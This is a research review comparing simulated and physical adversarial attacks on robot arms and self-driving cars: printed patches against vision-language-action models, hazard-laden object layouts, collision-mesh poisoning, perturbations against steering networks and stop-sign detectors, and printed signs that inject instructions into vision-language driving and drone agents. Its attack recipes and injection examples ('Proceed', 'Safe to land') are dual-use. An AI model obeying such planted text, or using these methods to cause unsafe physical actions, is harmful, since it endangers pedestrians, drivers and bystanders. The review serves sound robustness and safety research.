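Robustness tests with fixed disturbances are still common. *ADAPT* (2026) pulled a simulated humanoid's torso with forces of up to 60 N, after training with up to 40 N. *ADP* (2026) tested sudden changes in body speed of 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second, from four directions. One of its standard pushes delivers an impulse of 99 newton-seconds, about five times that of a 100 N push lasting 0.2 seconds. Surviving one such push is a different ability from withstanding a well-timed sequence of weaker ones.

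## Printed patches, planted objects and tampered simulators against robot arms

In the physical test on the walking robot, Shi and colleagues changed numbers inside the robot's software. Someone attacking a robot arm in a kitchen or warehouse may not need access to its software, because the arm's cameras record whatever is on the table. Several groups have used simulators to design objects that mislead such arms, then made the objects and tested them on real robots.

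### How a vision-language-action model moves an arm

Most of these arms run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and a text instruction and outputs movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, π0 and RDT, which also receive the arm's joint angles. Each movement command has seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it.

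Several groups attacked OpenVLA, a public model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure. OpenVLA turns the image into a list of vectors and converts them into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the instruction, and a final component decodes the result into a command. π0 and RDT instead start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of movements. These models learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. RDT's training data included more than a million recordings of robots at work.

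After carrying out one or more commands, the robot takes new images and the model predicts again. The robot can therefore recover from a single bad command, so an attack has to keep working while the arm moves. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond the Patch* with a small simulated policy that reaches for objects using a wrist camera. When an object was designed only to disturb the policy's movements, the policy missed its target in only 15% of runs, because it recovered once the object left the camera's view. An object designed to attract the gripper stayed in view and caused misses in 82% of runs.

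### From a simulated texture to a printed object

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model act wrongly when the pattern is in a camera's view. The attacker adds a trial pattern to simulated camera images, measures how the robot's behaviour changes, adjusts the pattern and repeats. The attacker also varies the pattern's apparent size, angle and brightness to prepare it for the real world, much as domain randomisation varies a simulator during training. Yang and colleagues put their pattern on a sphere with a 3-centimetre radius, and Lee and colleagues covered cubes and cylinders with theirs.

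In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the start of a run, then kept the patch unchanged for the rest of it. On one group of simulated tasks, 33% of runs failed when the attacker had seen 10 images and 74% when it had seen 30. The attacker also needed some information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image the model attended to.

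Printing and room lighting both change a pattern's colours. In simulation, Wang and colleagues blurred or compressed the images before the model received them, but the average failure rate stayed at about 80%, so their attack apparently did not depend on fine detail that a printer or camera might lose. Lee and colleagues tested a physical robot under different lighting. The robot missed its target in 60% to 73% of runs under steady dim or bright light, much as it did under normal light. It missed in 50% of runs when a monitor cast changing light on the scene.

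Viewpoint matters most for flat patches, which look narrow and distorted from the side. Lee and colleagues compared a flat patch with a patterned three-dimensional object in simulation. From almost straight ahead, the patch attracted the gripper in 73% of runs and the object did so in 78%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the rates fell to 11% and 34%.

Lee and colleagues' physical robot still missed its target in at least half of the runs when other objects covered 40% to 70% of the pattern. Yang and colleagues varied how many of a simulated robot's three cameras could see their sphere. The sphere lowered task success by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see it, but by 14 to 19 when only one could. Making the sphere larger did not necessarily strengthen the attack, because a 5-centimetre sphere often extended beyond the edge of the image.

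The arm also doesn't always move as the model commands. A controller converts each command into joint movements, and limits on position, speed and force can smooth or redirect the motion. If the model requests a movement of 10 millimetres to the right and the gripper moves 6 millimetres right and 3 millimetres up, the mismatch is √(4² + 3²) = 5 millimetres. These limits may weaken an attack that relies on rapid, jerky commands. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExecGap*, instead exploited them with a patch that pushes the model towards movements the arm performs poorly from its current posture.

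On one group of simulated tasks, Tang and colleagues' patch increased the average angle between commanded and actual movement from 15 to 34 degrees. Three earlier attacks increased it to only 19 to 22 degrees, but all four attacks reduced OpenVLA's success on those tasks to zero. Failure therefore did not require a large mismatch. On physical arms, the team reported only whether tasks succeeded, so those results do not show that the mismatch caused the failures.

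### Simulated and physical results

The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm completed its task, first without an attack and then under attack. Ranges cover several groups of tasks or several objects.

| Study and model | Attacker's knowledge | Success in simulation | Success on a robot | Robot trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, RDT | Outputs only | 58% → 27% | 43% → 18% | Not reported |
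| Yang and colleagues, π0 | Outputs only | 76% → 37% | 60% → 28% | Not reported |
| Lee and colleagues, small reaching policy | Full | 100% (by selection) → 15–19% | Not reported → 23–40% | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA, bottle task | Some internals, start of run | Not reported → 9–27% | 72% → 12% | 50 |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA, toy tiger task | Some internals, start of run | As above | 58% → 8% | 50 |
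| Tang and colleagues, OpenVLA on a Kinova arm | Full | 41–86% → 0% | 64% → 28% | 50 |
| Tang and colleagues, OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm | Full | As above | 74% → 36% | 50 |
| Tang and colleagues, π0 on a ROKAE arm | Full | 80–100% → 47–68% | 86% → 48% | 50 |

Only Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured much the same tasks in both settings. Yang and colleagues ran five tasks in each, including picking up bottles and pressing a stapler, and reported that 81% to 82% of the attack's effect transferred to the robot. Their transfer rate is

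(c_real − a_real) / (c_sim − a_sim),

where c is the success rate without the attack and a is the rate under attack. For RDT, this is (43.2 − 17.6) / (58.0 − 26.6), or about 82%.

Measured by the share of successful runs it removed, (c − a) / c, the attack was at least as strong on the physical robot as in simulation. This share was 54% in simulation and 59% on the robot for RDT, and 51% and 53% for π0. The previous figure makes the sphere seem almost a fifth weaker on the robot because the robot succeeded less often even without the sphere, which left fewer successes to remove.

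The choice of simulated setting made a much larger difference. The transfer rate is based on the simulator's easy mode, which has a clear table, while hard mode adds random lighting, varied materials and irrelevant objects. On the same five tasks in hard mode, the sphere cut both models' success rates from about 36% to about 2%, a relative loss of roughly 94%. Relying on hard mode would have greatly overestimated the drop in success on the physical robot.

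Lee and colleagues tested two objects in each of two physical scenes. The robot missed its target in 60% to 77% of physical runs, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. The simulated runs began only from positions where the policy normally succeeded. Lee and colleagues give no physical success rate without the attack, so some of the physical misses may have been ordinary failures. A better measure is how often the gripper went to the planted object, since ordinary failures would seldom take it there. It did so in 72% to 76% of simulated runs and 50% to 73% of physical ones. The attack therefore transferred to the physical robot, though it lost more of its effect in one scene than in the other. The attacked model was a small reaching policy, so these figures may not apply to vision-language-action models.

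Tang et al. and Wang et al. ran enough physical trials to show that their patches worked on robots, but their simulated tasks came from LIBERO, a public test collection, and did not copy the laboratory set-up. The differences between the two columns therefore reflect both the reality gap and differences in tasks, cameras and equipment. Sampling error is also considerable. With 50 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 64% to 28% on the Kinova arm is about 18 to 54 percentage points.

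Tang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt simulated comparisons between models. In simulation, their patch removed all of OpenVLA's successes but only 28% to 42% of π0's. On the same physical ROKAE arm, it removed 51% of OpenVLA's successes and 44% of π0's, a much smaller gap.

Wang and colleagues also tested OpenVLA on the same type of ROKAE arm, but it succeeded far less often with their patch than with Tang and colleagues' patch. One likely reason is that a rigid support kept Wang's 18-centimetre patch facing the camera, so the camera did not see it at an oblique angle. Tang and colleagues put their patch on the table and used an arm with a second camera on its wrist. The tasks and patches also differed, so the results do not isolate the effect of placement.

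None of the physical comparisons in the table includes a control patch printed with an ordinary picture. Han, Yao and colleagues ran this control in simulation in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026). OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 39.5% with the control patch. Part of the patches' effect in the physical tests may therefore come from having any unfamiliar object in view. That would still be a weakness, and an attacker could exploit it without optimising a pattern.

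### Demonstrations with few physical trials

Han and colleagues designed patches that look like ordinary pictures. In simulation, these caused 79% to 100% of runs to fail, depending on the model and the attacker's access. In their physical demonstration, an arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, but a test on one task doesn't show how often the attack would work.

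In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked world-action models, which both model how a scene changes and choose the robot's movements. With full access to one such model, FastWAM, they made a patch that reduced its success rate in simulation from 92.4% to zero. Two other models still succeeded in 87% and 89% of runs against patches made by the same method, so the FastWAM result is weak evidence about world-action models in general.

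Under attack, a physical arm running a separately trained version of FastWAM failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks. By the calculation used for the walking robots, ten failures in a row on a task are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The failures are strong evidence that the patch had an effect only if the robot usually succeeded without it. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time without the patch would still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time.

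Some results labelled "physical" come from simulation. Lu and colleagues use the word for patches computed on a model trained on recordings of real robots, but they tested those patches in the LIBERO simulator. Han and colleagues use it the same way in their simulated results. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a version of OpenVLA succeeded in 98% of runs without an attack, 6% with patches from a simulator-trained model and 40% with patches from the model trained on real recordings. These figures show that a patch can be less effective when the attacker's model and the victim have different training data, but they don't measure how well printed patches work.

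### Ordinary objects in dangerous arrangements

An attacker can also cause harm by rearranging objects that are already in the room. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can do this but cannot add objects, change the instruction or access the model. If a robot has to clear a desk and someone has balanced a heavy object on the item it will pick up first, the robot's usual movement makes the heavy object fall. The rearranged kitchens in Overcooked made an agent fail at its task, but here the robot can cause harm by carrying out its task as usual.

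Liu and colleagues built each test in a safe, a trap and a control version, all with the same objects and instruction. The usual movement completes the task without harm in the safe version, but the same movement causes an accident in the trap version. The control looks about as unusual as the trap but contains no hazard, for example because a heavy object stands beside another item instead of on top of it. Each trap had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot did nothing, and five volunteers had to find every layout plausible.

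The tests covered five action policies, including OpenVLA, π0 and RDT, and two world models, all in simulation. The models caused the accident in 79% to 93% of traps but in no more than 1.4% of the controls, so an unusual layout alone does not explain the accidents. In more than 90% of the pairs of safe and trap scenes, a model's first eight actions were the same in both scenes. People judged 30 of the scenes from the images and instructions and distinguished hazardous from harmless ones with 95.7% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, so the necessary information was usually visible.

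A model's accident rate was often close to its success rate on safe tasks. OpenVLA completed 81% of safe tasks and triggered 80% of traps, while π0 completed 96% and triggered 93%. We would expect this if a policy ignores the hazard and repeats its usual movement, in which case greater skill at the task makes an accident more likely.

Liu and colleagues ran the same trained versions of OpenVLA and π0 on physical robots, with 60 trials per model in each condition across three types of task. Both models often triggered the traps but hardly ever caused an accident in the control trials. A safety program that checked proposed actions reduced the physical accident rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points, so the rate without it averaged at least 61.7%. The researchers chose tasks that were practical to set up, so this figure may not hold for the whole collection.

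These traps may transfer well because they do not depend on exact colours or camera angles. A heavy object falls when its support moves, both in a simulator and on a real desk. Someone with access to the room can also manipulate all of the inputs the traps need, which is not true of many attacks that alter a simulated agent's observations.

The safety program was a vision-language model that Liu and colleagues had trained to predict the consequences of an action. In simulation, it reduced the five policies' accident rates to between 4% and 10%, but it also lowered their success rates on safe tasks by 4 to 9 percentage points. It worked almost as well on layouts excluded from its training, but those layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts, and nobody designed them to make the safety program fail.

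### Collision-mesh poisoning

An attacker with access to a simulator's files can corrupt the test without touching the robot or the room. Simulators commonly store two shapes for each object: a visual mesh, which determines what the camera sees, and a collision mesh, usually simpler, which determines where objects touch. In collision-mesh poisoning, the attacker alters the collision mesh so that a policy passes in the simulator but fails with the real object.

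Suppose an attacker shortens a shelf's collision mesh so that it ends 3 centimetres short of the shelf's visible edge. A policy trained in this simulator learns a shortcut that takes the arm 2 centimetres inside that edge. The simulator gives a false negative, registering no contact and a clearance of 1 centimetre, but a real arm following the same path hits the shelf. The camera images, the input x in the earlier notation, can be identical in both settings until impact, but the loss L(x) is zero in the simulator and positive in reality.

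Running more simulated trials or randomising friction, mass and lighting will not reveal the problem, because every run uses the same wrong shape.

Engineers can compare the two meshes, but a small malicious change could pass for a legitimate simplification, because developers often simplify collision shapes to make simulation faster. Repeating the test in another simulator helps only if that simulator uses an independently made model of the object. Measuring the real object, or repeating a sample of passed tests on a physical arm, checks the shape more directly. None of the robot-arm experiments above altered a collision mesh, so they give no success rate for this attack, and the concern is based instead on how simulators compute contact.

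## One attack on a virtual and a physical car

Most of the robot-arm studies used different tasks in simulation and in the laboratory, so they could not isolate the effect of the simulator. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) came closer to a controlled comparison by running the same 321 tests on a small self-driving car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. Some tests attacked the neural network that steers the car, and others applied ordinary disturbances such as blur.

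Most earlier attacks on steering networks were not tested on a physical car. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) measured steering errors on recorded road images, and *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road. A steering error on a recorded image does not change the next image, so tests on recorded images cannot show whether a moving car would recover from the error.

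### The car, its twin and three networks

The physical car was a Donkey Car, an inexpensive 1:16 scale model with a camera and a top speed of about 5 km/h. Its track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. Stocco and colleagues built the simulated track from a high-resolution photograph of the real one. They matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the physical camera's.

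Three networks, called DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, turned camera images into steering angles while the throttle stayed constant. Chauffeur has a memory and uses features of the last 100 images, which cover nearly five seconds of driving. The networks learned by imitating a person who drove 30 laps in each setting. The researchers trained one copy of each network on the simulated laps and another on the physical laps. All six copies then drove 50 laps in their own setting without leaving the track.

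Even in these undisturbed laps, the virtual and physical cars' positions on the track were distributed differently, and the physical car followed a less smooth path. Their steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions, so a component-level comparison of the networks' outputs would not have shown these differences.

### Nineteen corruptions and one perturbation

The ordinary disturbances were 19 image corruptions in five classes: noise, blur, weather effects, changes in brightness or contrast, and reduced resolution. A program applied each corruption to the camera images at five strengths. None of the corruptions used information about the network.

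The attack came from Wu and Ruan (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, and adds the same faint pattern to every frame. The attacker needs full access to the network and a recording of normal driving. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) set out the procedure in a longer paper with the same title. To push the car left, for example, the attacker starts with an empty pattern η and goes through the recording frame by frame:

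1. Add η to the frame. If the network already steers left, move on to the next frame.
2. Otherwise, use the gradient of the steering output to find a small change to the pixels that makes the network steer left.
3. Add part of this change to η, and scale η back if it exceeds the size limit.

During the drive, the program only has to add the finished pattern to each image. In Wu and Ruan's simulator, this shifted the steering by 0.10 to 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Random noise shifted it by 0.01, and a perturbation recalculated for every frame shifted it by about 0.5. The universal pattern causes a small error, but consistently in the same direction. Wu, Yunas and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot, the TurtleBot 3, and report that it was vulnerable, but their measurements come only from a simulator.

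Stocco and colleagues used two strengths of the pattern. At each strength, they pushed the car left or right for a whole lap, or attacked only near one of the four bends, which gave 12 attacked laps per network in each setting. They ran each of the 285 corruption tests and 36 attack tests once in simulation and once on the physical car, for a total of 642 one-lap runs.

A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track. The researchers scored each lap's severity from 0, for a clean lap, to 15, for leaving the track early and not returning. Brief departures scored between 2 and 6.

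### Opposite results

Corruptions tended to do more harm on the physical car than in simulation. Of the 285 pairs of runs, 76 scored worse on the physical car, 44 scored worse in simulation, and 165 scored the same in both.

The number of failed laps hardly differed, with 197 in simulation and 206 on the physical car. The larger difference was in recovery. The simulated car returned to the track in 45 of its failed laps, but the physical car did so in only 15. The effect also depended on the corruption:

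| Corruption | Pairs of runs | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The physical car completed fewer clean laps than its virtual twin under blur and under changed brightness or contrast, but did slightly better under the other three classes of corruption. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of corruptions, and a test with more kinds of noise and fewer kinds of blur might have favoured the physical car.

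The attack did more harm in simulation than on the physical car. Of the 36 pairs, 16 had a worse score in simulation and 20 had the same score in both.

| Network | Attacked laps failed in simulation | Attacked laps failed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Twelve of the 20 equal pairs came from DAVE-2, which received the worst possible score in every attacked lap in both settings, so the physical car could not have scored worse than the simulated one. Of the 16 pairs that were worse in simulation, eight came from Chauffeur, and in four of those laps the simulated car returned to the track. The other eight came from Epoch, and in six of those the physical car also failed, but later in the lap. In ten pairs, eight of them from Chauffeur, the attack made the simulated car fail while the physical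 car drove a clean lap.

DAVE-2 had the fewest failures under corruptions and the most under attack. Robustness to ordinary disturbances was therefore a poor predictor of robustness to attack, as it was for the Atari policies Korkmaz tested.

### Are rendered images easier to attack?

Stocco and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker effect on the physical car to noise. They think a precise perturbation is less effective on real images, which vary with lighting and sensor noise, than on a simulator's clean images, which have predictable pixel values.

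Noise in the image would not by itself cancel a constant pattern. Suppose a network's steering output is a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. If n is the camera noise in a frame, the attack changes the output by

w · (x + n + η) − w · (x + n) = w · η,

which does not depend on n. Real networks are not linear, so noise may have some effect, but the account is more plausible as a claim about training. A network that learns from varied images may come to rely less on faint patterns, which would make w · η smaller. Training a network on simulated images with realistic noise would test this, but Stocco and colleagues did not do so.

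Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the images from differences between the networks. The simulated and physical cars used separately trained copies, and the researchers computed a new pattern from each copy's training images. Chauffeur's physical copy may have been more robust by chance, or the search may have found a weaker pattern for it. In the robot contests, separately trained victims with the same body differed widely in robustness. Training several copies of Chauffeur in each setting would have shown how much its robustness varies. The 12 attacked laps are a poor substitute because they reuse the same network and a few patterns.

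The cars' mechanics offer another possible explanation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, later sent identical commands to a Donkey Car and its digital twin. On left turns, the real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres and the twin's was 0.98. After one metre of such a turn, the real car would have moved about 27 centimetres sideways from its original line and the twin about 47, on a track whose edges are 26 centimetres from its centre. A twin that turns too sharply would leave the track sooner after the same steering error, but it could also return more easily, as the simulated car did in the corruption tests. However, in the earlier study, Stocco and colleagues had calibrated their car's steering, so the mismatch may have been smaller.

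The 2025 experiments suggest that differences between simulated and real images can matter more than differences in mechanics. The same version of DAVE-2, trained only on real images, drove in every setting. On a course with an obstacle on a bend, it failed all five simulated runs and none of the five real ones. It also failed all five runs when it drove the physical car using simulated images, so the images were enough to cause the failures. It completed all five runs in mixed reality, where a program drew virtual obstacles into the real camera's images.

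In another room, the same network failed all three real runs but none of the three simulated ones. Simulation therefore showed failures that did not occur in reality in one room and missed real failures in the other. Mixed reality matched the real outcome in both rooms. These tests included no attacks, but the same set-up could be used to test one network against one pattern on both simulated and real images with the same car, which would remove the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

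### Would simulation be enough?

Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation without also using a physical car, because no attack had a worse effect on the physical car than on the virtual one. They also write that simulated attacks overestimate the number of failures. These statements are consistent if simulation is used as a conservative test, so that a car that survives a simulated attack should also survive it on the track.

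The evidence for such a filter is weak. The cars failed 22 of the 36 attack tests in both settings, failed 10 only in simulation and passed 4 in both. No car passed a test in simulation and then failed it on the track, but only the four tests passed in simulation could have revealed such a miss, and all four were of Chauffeur. Even if those four tests were independent, finding no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

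Simulated attacks can also be too strict a filter. If developers had required a network to pass every simulated attack, they would have rejected all three networks, including Chauffeur, which failed none of its attacked laps on the physical car. They might then have spent time defending Chauffeur against a weakness that its physical copy did not show.

Simulation clearly fails as a filter for ordinary disturbances. In an analysis of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, the physical car failed 25. Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which of these tests to repeat on the physical car. They ran each network many times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of the network, and used the spread of the steering angles to measure its uncertainty. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty in simulation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures with 42 physical runs.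 Choosing 42 tests at random would have caught about 12.

Each test was also run only once per setting, although outcomes can vary between runs. A different driving system in the 2025 study, one with a depth sensor, failed four of eight real runs on an identical course. Some of the differences between paired corruption runs may therefore be due to chance.

In both simulation and the physical test, a program added the pattern after the camera had recorded the image, so neither result covers an attacker who has no access to the software. The experiment tested whether a digital attack works on a network that drives a physical car, but not whether a printed or projected pattern would still work when recorded by the camera. The physical car was also small, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 review of driving research that physical tests on scaled cars do not establish that results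 transfer to full-size vehicles.

### Attacks measured only on small physical cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, added attacks that pass through the camera. They used two types of small car, but their main measurements come from a Yahboom X3, whose network chooses a point on the road to steer towards. They made ten runs per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

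| Attack | How it works | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal driving | 0.018 |
| Fast gradient sign method | One gradient step per image, added in software | 0.272 |
| Projected gradient descent | Ten gradient steps from a random start, added in software | 0.419 |
| Projected lines | A projector shows false lane markings on the track | 0.274 |
| Dropped frames | Software discards camera images | 0.083 |

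The projected lines disturbed the steering about as much as the single-step attack did, but required no access to the car's software. Software perturbations are therefore not always stronger than physical attacks.

The two gradient attacks allowed large changes to the image. They could change each value in the network's rescaled input by up to 1, which is about 57 steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale. Many studies of image classifiers allow only 8. The ten-step attack first changed each value by a random amount of up to 1, and could then move it by no more than 0.1 from there. Much of its pattern may therefore have been random noise, so the results are weak evidence of how well carefully optimised perturbations work.

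The ten-step attack also slowed the car's computer, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%. Stale images could have caused part of the steering error, although dropping frames reduced the rate even more and caused only a small deviation.

Nguyen and colleagues ran no matching simulations, so their results cannot be used to test the finding that simulated cars are easier to attack. They also did not measure whether the cars left the lane. Stocco and colleagues would count a large steering deviation as a failure only if the car left the track.

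An older result suggests that steering errors caused by objects can transfer well to the physical world. *PhysGAN* (2020) designed roadside signs that shifted a network's steering by up to 21.85 degrees, and by up to 19.17 degrees in physical case studies. These are maximum steering errors, so they do not show how often a car would leave the road.

### Signs that give instructions

Some newer driving agents use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. An attacker can try to direct such an agent with a written sign. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions for a model in material it reads. People can read these signs, unlike the meaningless patterns on the robot-arm patches.

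Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for effective signs in two stages. A language model first suggested short commands, then used the results of each attempt to suggest others. A second program then chose among the best commands and varied the colours of the letters and background to find one sign that worked on many images. The attacker had to know the agent's task and standing instructions, but otherwise needed only to submit images and read the answers.

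A sign's colours affected whether the attack worked. A sign reading "Proceed" sent a car through a pedestrian crossing in one colour scheme but not in another. The wording usually mattered more than the colours. In a drone-landing task using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with optimised colours and poorly chosen words, 26% with good words in plain colours, and 73% with the full method.

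For driving, Burbano and colleagues added signs digitally to real street photographs. On images not used in the search, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. The open model InternVL did so in 51% of cases, but also in 33% without a sign.

They then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the wrong command in 4% of cases. With an instruction to proceed printed on a sign, the rate rose to 88% when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it stood beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. One GPT-4o answer mentioned a possible collision but still gave the command to proceed because of the sign.

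Printing did not noticeably weaken the attack, whereas Stocco and colleagues found that their digital pattern was less effective on the physical car. Text may transfer more easily because the models have learned to read it in many fonts, sizes and lighting conditions. However, the street photographs and the robot tests used different scenes and commands, so the similar rates do not measure a reality gap. Burbano and colleagues also calculated the robot's rates from its commands on separate photographs rather than by counting collisions. Both models date from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

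Their simulated drone did act on its commands. Without a sign, it chose the safer of two roofs in every run. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the hazardous roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its view changed during the approach.

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a moving vehicle, a small commercial car called LIMO. A patch shaped like a stop sign helped make the car ignore the sign in four runs. The researchers also gave the car the malicious instruction directly as a user command, so the result does not show what the patch could do alone.

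Ignoring all written text would block these attacks, but a car must sometimes obey an unexpected sign, such as one held by a road worker. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) proposes a defence that judges whether a sign is relevant to the agent's task. In one edited street scene, a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" made an unprotected model turn, although its user had told it to drive ahead. The protected agent judged the billboard irrelevant and continued straight.

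## When a fooled sign detector does and does not change the driving

A model that turns one photograph into one command, as in Burbano and colleagues' tests with printed signs, cannot use later images to correct a mistake. A moving car takes dozens of images of the same sign, and many driving systems process them in several stages before sending a command to the brakes. An attack can therefore fool the detector in most images without changing how the car drives.

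### From the camera image to the brakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied a driving system with four stages:

1. A detector, which is a neural network, looks for signs in each camera image separately.
2. A tracker links detections across images. It starts tracking a sign after H consecutive images with a detection and drops it after R consecutive images without one.
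3. A planner decides to stop at the line if the tracker currently lists a stop sign.
4. A controller turns that decision into braking.

The tracker filters out most isolated detector mistakes. In Baidu Apollo, a driving system used in industry, the tracker adds a sign to its list after four consecutive detections (H = 4) and drops it after six consecutive misses (R = 6). If the detector misses the sign in three images and then finds it again, the sign stays on the list and the planner does not react. At 20 images a second, an attacker has to hide the sign for 0.3 seconds without a break before the tracker drops it. The attacker must then prevent four consecutive detections until the car can no longer stop in time. A false sign also needs four consecutive detections, so if a poster fools the detector in only three consecutive images, the tracker does not pass the false sign to the planner.

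Later stages can also make an error worse. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes an attacker who fires timed laser pulses at a car's laser scanner to create a moving "ghost" vehicle. The ghost may be too far away to cause hard braking by itself, but the planner may brake anyway if the software predicts that the ghost will move into the car's path. According to the review, an attack that hides a road sign can succeed only if it works in nearly every image and the car does not know about the sign from a map.

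An attack succeeds at the component level if it changes the output of one part, such as the sign detector, and at the system level if it changes what the car does, for example by making it cross a stop line. Few studies measure the car's behaviour. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) found 9,748 papers in a database search, kept 1,125 after filtering by publication venue, and ended with 21 highly relevant to system-level attacks.

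### Why braking distance matters

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels

d = v² / (2a).

The table applies this formula to the speeds and braking rates that Wang and colleagues used.

| Speed | Distance when braking hard (6.0 m/s²) | Distance when braking gently (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
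| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

To stop at the line, the car needs the sign on its tracker's list while it still has room to stop under full braking. Hiding the sign at 40 metres does not prevent the car from stopping in time if the detector finds the sign again at 25 metres and the car needs only 20 metres to stop.

### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that put printed patterns on stop signs, using five combinations of attack and detector across four detectors. No code was available for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt two and used images supplied by the creators of the third. One rebuilt attack hid the sign in 61.0% of images under the original test conditions, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

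The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them on a real road with a phone, at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At each step, a program took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly counted the sign as detected or missed, using the detection rates measured on the video.

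At the component level, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of images, averaged over the nine bands. At the system level, none of them made the car cross the stop line at any speed where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. Each condition had ten runs.

The attacks mostly worked at distances where fooling the detector did not keep the car from stopping in time. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector YOLO v3 still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of images, so the tracker listed the sign early enough.

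The 71.2% also overstates what that attack did to its detector, YOLO v2. This detector never found an ordinary stop sign more than 20 metres away, so five of the nine bands counted as almost complete successes for the attack. The same calculation for an ordinary sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points and left the tracker few extra errors to correct. All of the increase came within 10 metres of the sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

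### Designing an attack for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to the way attackers design the patterns. As with the robot-arm patches, attackers optimise a pattern at many apparent sizes, and earlier attacks on signs had used all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = f · L / D,

where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of images in which the sign has a size close to s is proportional to 1/s². Sizes near 50 pixels are therefore four times as common as sizes near 100, and the new design sampled them in that proportion.

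The other change was to optimise the pattern only for distances that can affect the outcome, from the braking distance to the furthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign. A narrower range also makes the search easier. In a separate simulated test of one attack, a pattern optimised for a narrow range of sizes hid the sign in 81.1% of images at 15 to 20 metres, compared with 1.0% for a pattern optimised for a wide range.

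The table gives the share of runs in which the simulated car crossed the stop line. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
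| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised violations by around 70 percentage points on average. The new mix of sizes alone raised them by 20 points, and the restricted range alone raised them by 28. Average component-level success rose much less, from 55% to just over 73%. Within the distances that mattered, it rose from 31% to 69%.

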